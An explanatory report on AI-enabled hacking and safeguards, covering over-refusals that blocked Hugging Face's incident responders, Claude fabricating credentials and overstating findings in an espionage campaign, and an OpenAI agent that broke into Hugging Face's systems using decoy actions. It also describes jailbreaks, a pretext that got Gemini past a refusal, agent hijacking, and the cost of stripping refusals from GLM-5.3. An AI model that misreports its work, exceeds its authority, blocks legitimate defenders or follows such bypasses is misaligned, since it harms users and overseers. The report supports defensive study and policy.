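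A stricter filter blocks more attackers but also more legitimate users. Suppose a host gets 100,000 requests about software flaws, 100 of them from attackers. Its filter blocks 95 per cent of the attackers' requests and 2 per cent of everyone else's. It stops 95 harmful requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for each harmful one. If the host tightens the filter until it blocks 99 per cent of attackers' requests and 10 per cent of the rest, it stops four more harmful requests and about 8,000 more legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the attackers would have done with the answers to those four requests. To block more harmful requests and fewer legitimate ones, the host needs more information, such as who is asking or what else the account has been doing.

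### What hosts have caught and missed

Anthropic described the best-known case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The hackers had claimed to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and had split the job into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

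The safeguards therefore failed at first, but monitoring later caught the group. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts it found and warned the affected organisations. Some victims had already lost data before the accounts were closed. If the hackers had run a downloaded model on their own servers, no AI company would have had records that could reveal their activity.

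Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that security companies usually share so that others can look for the same attacker. Outsiders could therefore confirm very little of its account, and could not check the link to China or the estimate of how much the model did. The company did include some unflattering facts, such as that Claude sometimes made up login details or overstated what it had found. It's reasonable to believe that the campaign happened but to treat the 80 to 90 per cent figure as a rough estimate, since only Anthropic has the records.

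Criminals have also got past access controls. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how its Gemini model at first refused to help a hacker linked to China, but gave useful answers after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition.

The same Google report describes Russian state hackers whose malware, while running, got its commands from Qwen, an open-weight model. The hackers reached Qwen through a hosting service, so even people who use open models sometimes run them on a server where somebody could notice them. Saxe adds in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the security company CrowdStrike has documented attackers using AI to write the programs that control hacked machines.

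These reports don't show what share of misuse the hosts catch, because a host can report only the misuse it finds. A company that has banned 50 hacking groups may have missed five others or 500 others.

### How hard the safeguards are to defeat

Testers can measure the misses more directly by acting as attackers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute covers two years of such testing, on models released up to October 2025. The institute found universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on many different harmful requests, in every system it tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

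The effort needed to defeat safeguards has risen a lot, at least for some models. The institute asked two leading systems, released six months apart, for help with misusing biology. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much work. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. Seven hours of work wouldn't stop a state hacking group, but it would probably deter most people acting on a whim. A real attacker would also risk losing their account, which the testers probably didn't because the institute worked with the companies.

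Biology is one of the best-defended subjects. The same model's safeguards were usually much easier to bypass on other subjects, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. This is partly because a subject with few innocent uses is easier to block without annoying customers, and hacking has many.

Some closed models are also poorly protected. The institute could defeat open-weight models far faster than the best-defended closed ones, but about as fast as it could defeat closed models from less careful companies. The amount of work a developer had put into its defences mattered most, while differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The non-profit FAR.AI also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two newer closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's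 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Hosting a model lets its developer protect it, but some developers do this much better than others. Companies that run open-weight models can add Shieldstral, a small classifier released by Mistral. It helps an honest company limit misuse by its customers, but an attacker will leave it out.

### Two tests of a Chinese open-weight model

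Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is a good test of how well trained refusals work without a host's safeguards. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, gave it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both good and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it, so refusals that would have hindered an attacker also hindered safety researchers.

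The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same model more cautious in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers downloaded the weights, ran them on their own servers and sent 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when the testers left out the openly malicious framing and gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step.

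SaferAI's and CAISI's results are compatible if GLM-5.2 responds mostly to how a request is worded. Such refusals stop people who reveal that they are criminals, which competent criminals rarely do. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the test, though less often than other Chinese models.

The comparison was slightly uneven. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers face, but tested Z.ai's model from downloaded weights rather than through Z.ai's own service, which may refuse more. The downloaded version is still the right one to test when deciding whether to publish weights, because an attacker will use it. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place and warned that anyone who hosts the weights can get around them, so an attacker could get at least as much from the model as CAISI did.

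GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of the public attacks CAISI tried succeeded. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks CAISI developed specially, though not as long as the closed American models. Users want this protection and have no reason to remove it, so training can help even after the weights are public.

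### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

The next version, GLM-5.3, was much better at hacking. Z.ai warned about the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A month after the release, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of the model. These are very probably the findings that the House chairmen cited in November without naming the model.

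One part of the work measured the models' ability to exploit software. On known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 tasks that involved taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. The gaps between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be chance, but the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 looks real.

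The researchers also tried the model on current software. In a day, and with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention. Running the model for this would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

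The other part tested the safeguards. GLM-5.3 refuses plain requests to attack a critical system. The researchers tried three simple ways round this in a simulated setting, 50 times per variant, and the model complied 64, 92 and 100 per cent of the time. Permanently removing the refusals cost about $4,400 in computing time, and they estimated that an experienced team would need only about $1,200. The altered model refused between 2 and 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90 per cent before, and did no worse on science questions. Other people had posted modified versions online within days of the release, so most attackers wouldn't need to remove the refusals themselves.

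Fasano and colleagues say that these attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, explains that only the technique with the 64 per cent success rate could be tried on Claude, and Claude refused. The other two need more control over the model than Anthropic gives its customers. The comparison therefore reflects the difference between hosting a model and publishing it much more than how well each company trained its model to refuse. If Z.ai had offered GLM-5.3 only through its own service, it could have ruled out the same two techniques.

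Anthropic has an interest in these results. It doesn't publish its weights, GLM-5.3 is a cheaper rival, and the report ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) treats the report as part of a wider dispute between Amodei and Nvidia's Huang, in which both sides have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic says in the report that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", but Vonk notes that it doesn't mention the two weeks Z.ai spent on safety work. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machines, thinks Anthropic's concern can be both sincere and convenient.

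Others can download and test an open model, so readers don't have to rely on Anthropic's word. CAISI had published its own assessment 12 days earlier. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but placed it about four months behind the best American models. On the Chrome test, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 per cent, while the best American result was 100 per cent. On another test, the scores were 9.4 and 44.4 per cent. These gaps look far larger than those Anthropic reported, partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American result, while Anthropic compared it with a model it had announced in April.

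AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best performance Irregular had seen from an openly available model. All three groups therefore agree that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable for an open model, though they agree less clearly on how close it is to the frontier.

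None of these tests measures how much harm the model has caused. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly blamed a serious attack on it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the argument for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face couldn't at first, even with a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

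### Building protection into the weights

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge, so researchers have tried to keep models from learning it in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. It then simulated an attack by retraining the models on that kind of text.

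The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of retraining on 300 million tokens, or roughly 225 million words. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few dozen rounds. The filtering did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities and, according to Casper and colleagues, used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. But it also removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

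Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, and his colleagues write in a 2026 paper that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the job sufficiently laborious. His earlier claim, quoted in a University of Oxford press release (2025), that a model with this kind of filtering had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even if someone tried to retrain it, is therefore too strong as a general rule. An attacker who has 300 million tokens of good material on biological weapons may not need the model's help anyway. It is easier to get round the filtering by giving the model dangerous information directly, for instance with a search tool, because the filtered models could still use such information.

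It's also unclear how well the method works on larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and a more capable model might piece together what the filter removed. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a lot. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking.

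Filtering also gives a developer's honest customers in virology a worse model, and training a separate version for them would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a cheaper method, called GRAM, that AE Studio and Anthropic have worked on. GRAM adds small groups of extra weights, called modules, to every layer of the model, with one module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a text about viruses, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. But the training then updates the module more often than the general weights, and sometimes doesn't update the general weights at all. Most of what the model learns about viruses therefore ends up in the module, and the developer can remove it by deleting the module.

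The researchers first tested removable modules on children's stories, with one module for each of four topics. When they deleted a module, the model did almost exactly as badly on that topic as if it had never read a story about it. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on ordinary text plus small amounts of material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting the modules worked nearly as well as filtering that material out of the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore by malicious retraining. They also tried a method meant to make a finished model forget, but retraining recovered almost all the knowledge, so the method had only suppressed it.

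Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and filtering would need 16 separate training runs to offer the same choice. The modules also did better than filtering when half of the training text had no topic labels, which much real training data would also lack. The filtered model learned from dangerous texts that the filter had missed, while in the modular model much of the same material still ended up in the right module.

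The researchers tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that the method worked better as the models grew, compared with ordinary models of the same size. But a bigger model with its virology module deleted still knew more virology than a smaller one. A frontier model could therefore know a dangerous amount even if the deletion worked as well as it did in these experiments. The researchers also haven't worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, which it would have to do before anyone could sell it. GRAM hasn't been used in any Anthropic product, and the company is "not sure it ever will be."

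A developer could use the modules in two ways. It could delete the dangerous ones before publishing the weights, which is why Amodei mentioned this research in July as a possible way to make open models safer, according to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*. Or it could host the complete model and switch on the virology module only for laboratories it trusts. Restricting access this way would work quite well for virology, because most customers wouldn't need the module. It would help less with hacking, because a bank's security team and the people trying to rob the bank would both want the cybersecurity module, and the host would still have to tell them apart.

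### When safeguards refuse a defender

This confusion caused problems for Hugging Face in July 2026, when an AI agent that later turned out to be OpenAI's broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder collected passwords and moved between several groups of servers over a weekend. An AI system that sorts through security alerts first spotted the intruder. The responders then wanted AI to help them work out what it had really done from a log of more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys.

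Ng recounted that the hosted models the responders tried first refused to help. To analyse the attack, the responders had to send them large amounts of the attacker's own commands and code, and Hugging Face explained that the hosts' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

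Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model and set it up on their own machines before an attack. It also wrote that "this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and told the companies concerned about its experience. The caveat is sensible, because the refusals were a mistake about one customer and the same filter may have correctly blocked similar material from others.

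Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told TechCrunch that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Papadatos opposes publishing models with dangerous abilities.

Nobody knows how often hosted models fail defenders like this. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 wrongly refuses harmless requests at one of the lowest rates of any recent model. But a model that rarely refuses ordinary requests can still block nearly every log of a real attack, because such logs look like attacks. A better test for defenders would use the material that responders handle. Hosts could also publish how many security professionals complain about refusals and how many of those complaints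 are justified.

### Verified users

When a host can't tell from a request's content whether to allow it, it can try to assess the sender. Anthropic and OpenAI both run verified-user programmes, which relax some filters for customers who show who they are and what they do. In April 2026 OpenAI said it was expanding its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams", according to FIR Risk's *The April Inflection*.

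Verification changes the mix of people behind the requests in the earlier example. If attackers send one in 1,000 requests from the general public but only one in 100,000 from verified users, the host can block far fewer requests from verified users and still let very few attackers through, while keeping the strict filter for the public. This is the main way to block fewer defenders and let fewer attackers through at the same time, and it works only on a server that the host controls.

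Z.ai tried something similar with GLM-5.3. During the staged release, it reserved the model's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, whom they interviewed, knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. But the restriction lost most of its purpose once Z.ai released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking.

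Verification can also let in the wrong people. The group that used Mythos Preview without permission got in partly with a real contractor's login, and checking that contractor's identity would not have kept the group out. This becomes more likely as a programme grows. If 5,000 people have verified access, and each has a one in 1,000 chance in a given year of losing a password or lending it to the wrong person, the chance of at least one such lapse that year is more than 99 per cent. The host therefore has to keep monitoring accounts even after verifying their owners.

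Access controls will exclude some legitimate users. Z.ai defended publishing its weights by arguing that small security teams can't get into the closed developers' programmes. Z.ai benefits from saying so, but the problem is plausible. A bank can show its registration papers and point to a security department, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have neither. A researcher in a country that the host distrusts may be refused whatever papers they have. SaferAI's unfinished benchmark suggests that independent testers also need some form of verified access.

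Another difficulty is that a company applying for access during a break-in may not get it until the intruder has gone. Hugging Face could have applied in advance, but it would still have had to send stolen passwords to another company's servers. Laws or contracts prevent some organisations from doing this, so they need a model they can run themselves. But GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which a small charity or clinic is unlikely to have. It could rent servers, or use the model through a hosting company and accept that its data will leave its premises.

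Some security specialists think hosts and governments put too much effort into separating attackers from defenders. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from attackers. Saxe also wants the debate to move on from denying attackers access to frontier models.

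When a hosted model refuses to do something that an altered copy of the downloadable model GLM-5.3 will do for the price of rented servers, the refusal delays defenders and barely slows a well-organised attacker. It may still stop people who lack the skill or money to run the copy. When the hosted model is much better than anything available for download, an attacker who gets caught has no equally good alternative, so strict filters with exceptions for verified defenders are worth the trouble.

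## How long restriction delays the spread of a capability

The capability lag is the time it takes for an open-weight model, which attackers can download, to match a closed model's ability. For hacking, the lag is currently measured in months, so restricting access mostly delays misuse.

### How far open models trail on hacking

The most detailed measurement of this delay is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave models 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a weak code. Eighteen were easy enough for someone with a technical job but little security experience, while eight would normally require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

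Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the institute's earlier internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months.

Open models did worse on a long simulated attack called The Last Ones. The model starts with a foothold in a company's network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier for hacking. Across both kinds of test, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months.

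AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It is also unclear from them whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan. And the simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders.

The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at the long attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. For the price of one long attack with Opus 4.5, an attacker could try about 70 times with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds by luck, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

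The study probably underestimates the open models slightly, since AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them. It covers only hacking, and the July result is based on just two open models. The closed models that those two matched date from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. The study therefore doesn't show whether open models would match those jumps as quickly.

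Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the best American models on two cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the best American models averaged 76, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in about 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so the scores reflect more capability than an ordinary customer could get from those models.

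But K3 did complete the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, so the lag on that measure was less than four months. By the time of the K3 test, the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven attempts out of ten, so the lag is longer if we measure it by reliable success. At K3's rate, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and on a real network the failed attempts might set off alarms.

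Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on the firm's long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and K3 has now solved some too. But the best closed models are still clearly better at sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks.

The newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), used three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four and five months after Mythos 5 came out. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that on the first network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1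 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Each of K3.1 Pro's successes cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, but they show no sign of a large gap.

Neither model got into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has no deliberately planted way in. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that the two OpenAI models in its title, with their safeguards switched off, broke into the network in every completed run. AISI thinks the lag has stayed roughly the same since July, while open models have become more capable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027.

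The lag in general ability looks similar. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that the time open models take to catch up on general benchmarks has halved with each new generation of closed models. AISI's December result doesn't show the lag on hacking shrinking like that. It would also be risky to assume that the halving will continue, because training and testing a model takes time even for a developer that knows exactly what to copy.

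### When the clock starts

Measuring the lag from public release can leave out much of a developer's lead. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it internally until April and then sells it, and an open model matches it in September. The published lag would be five months, although the company was ahead for eight. If the company had never released the model, no published figure would include those eight months. Anthropic's Model 2, for example, is unreleased, so outsiders can't include it in such a comparison.

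When closed developers hold back more of their best models, the lag between released closed and open models can shrink while the closed developers' real lead grows. Open developers also keep models private for a while before publishing them, so the gap in what the companies can build may be smaller than the gap in what they have released.

A company's private lead helps defenders only if they can use the model or the company fixes flaws for them. In the example, a bank that gets access in April has five months to prepare, no matter how early the company finished training. Glasswing's partners had longer to prepare because they got their model before the public did.

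Keeping a model private also prevents competitors from training on its answers. Once the company sells access, they can start collecting them.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. In the original method, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by Nathan Lambert, explains that this isn't possible through an API, because the customer doesn't see those probabilities. Someone copying a closed model has to work with its text, so they send it many tasks, discard the bad answers, and train the student to predict the good ones piece by piece.

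The most useful text is the teacher's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. A student trained only on final answers learns much less about how to solve new problems. Closed developers usually hide the chain of thought. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, lists several ways a competitor can still get some of it, such as asking the teacher to explain each step, correct a draft of someone else's reasoning, or grade answers and justify the grades. Honest customers make the same requests, so distillation is hard to detect.

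How much the student learns depends partly on how many of the teacher's answers its developer collects and how much computing power the developer has for training. A teacher's answers also can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The student has to make these attempts itself, and producing them takes most of the computing power used at that stage. Copying a teacher is also difficult. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert reports that some teachers unexpectedly make the student worse, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one.

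The teacher's safeguards mostly don't transfer to the student. The teacher's filters stay on the host's servers, and a student trained on thousands of helpful coding answers has few refusals to learn from. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a distilled model may code well but have little of its teacher's safety training. The student's developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but that takes separate work.

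A host's filters might also limit which abilities a competitor can copy. The Decoder suggests that K3 was good at most things but weak at building exploits because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, which would have left Moonshot with few such answers to train on. That was plausible in July, but later results suggest that filters may not protect for long. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits within weeks, and K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated attacks by the end of the year. Their developers either got round the filters or taught the models these skills another way.

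### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

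Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check those records, though Anthropic said other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The White House made a similar accusation in April, in a memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The government gave far more detail on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since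 at least late 2024. Z.ai allegedly used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the government had directed them.

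None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies, the Associated Press (2026) reported. It also said that AI companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The ministry had already responded similarly to the accusation about Kimi K3, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Distillation is common, and the American agencies accept that it can be legitimate, but this doesn't answer the allegation that the companies used fraudulent accounts to get around a ban on their access.

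### How much of the catching up distillation explains

Even if every allegation is true, we don't know how much longer the Chinese companies would have taken without American models to learn from. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. The agencies go further and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

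Lambert estimates that, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the February figures for Moonshot and MiniMax come to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. His own team used 20 billion tokens of examples to fine-tune Olmo 3, so the two companies had enough to improve their models noticeably. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. Lambert still doubts that distillation was crucial, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

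Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer moves into a new field, where a first batch of good answers gives the student model something to build on. The developer still has a lot of work to do after that, and reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of a model's performance. If Lambert is right, distillation is becoming less important even though distillation campaigns are getting larger.

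The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. The dates suggest that any effect was small, which is closer to Lambert's view. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in all when Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have collected answers from Fable 5 in that time and used them in the last stages of training, but those answers can't account for most of what K3 can do. Older Claude models could have contributed more.

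There is a similar problem with the advisory's claim that the widely quoted $5.6 million cost of training DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. Most of the American models it lists as sources for DeepSeek, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the first version of V3, so they could only have helped with later versions.

Distillation probably shortens the lag, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is the main reason models catch up. If it isn't, blocking the companies' accounts would gain defenders only a little time. Blocking would also be hard, and Lambert thinks that preventing distillation completely is nearly impossible while a model is on sale. The agencies suggest that hosts give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. That might work for a while, but a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers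 without knowing it, and may be using the model to defend a network.

### What a breach does to the time gained

Restriction can also end suddenly, if someone steals the weights and publishes them. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that an open model will catch up after L months, and that until then the closed model faces a constant risk of a breach, at a rate of h per month. The chance that nobody has breached it after t months is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Adding up that chance over the whole period from 0 to L gives the expected protected time in months:

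(1 − e^(−hL)) / h

| Months until an open model catches up | Expected protected time at 2% a month | Expected protected time at 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 5.2 months | 4.2 months |
| 12 | 10.7 months | 7.0 months |
| 24 | 19.1 months | 9.1 months |

The higher breach rate shortens the expected protection by one month if the developer's lead is 5.5 months, the middle of AISI's range, and by ten months if the lead is two years. The loss is smaller with a short lead because the lead often runs out before anyone breaches the model. At 10 per cent a month, the model has a 58 per cent chance of staying secure for 5.5 months but only a 9 per cent chance of staying secure for two years. At that rate, the expected protection cannot exceed ten months, however long the lead is.

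Breaches therefore matter most when the lead is long. The current lead in hacking is short enough that a developer could make up for the higher breach rate by staying two months further ahead.

The breach rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Keeping the rate constant is also a simplification, because a model two years ahead of all others would attract more determined thieves. The calculation assumes that a breach gives every attacker the model at once, as a leak onto the internet would. A secret theft by a state would end the protection only against that state.

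### What defenders can do with the time

Five months is long enough to fix a lot of software, since a developer can often write and test a patch in days or weeks. Installing patches can take longer. A browser updates itself overnight, but a hospital scanner or a factory's control system may need the manufacturer's approval and a planned shutdown, and some old machines will never get the patch.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. A small charity that can't get this access depends on its software suppliers to use the time well. It can still take the general precautions the National Cyber Security Centre recommends, such as getting the basics of its security right. A network that limits how far an intruder can move is safer even against flaws nobody has found yet.

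General precautions are also useful because defenders have to keep preparing for stronger models. By the time K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra was breaking into a network that neither of them could. Someone who had fixed every flaw Mythos 5 could find would need to search again with GPT-6 Astra, and might have only a few months before attackers could download a similar model.

Five months would not be enough for vaccines, Amodei's example of a slower defence. The first widely tested Covid-19 vaccines won approval in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and most people waited longer for a dose. That was exceptionally fast, and the developers knew which virus they were working against. If an open model caught up with a dangerous closed one after 5.5 months, a vaccine project started when the closed model was released would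 probably still be in trials. Governments could make DNA suppliers screen orders sooner than that, but building vaccine factories or improving ventilation in public buildings takes years.

AISI measured only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so the lag in biology may be quite different. A restriction that has to last for years also loses the most protection to a breach. At a breach rate of 10 per cent a month, even a two-year lead would give about nine months of expected protection, less time than the Covid-19 vaccines needed. A developer can reduce the risk of a breach by improving its security, but it can't stop competitors from catching up. Filtering the training data could still help after a breach, because the stolen model would never have learned the filtered material.

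## What the July 2026 OpenAI incident showed about hidden failures

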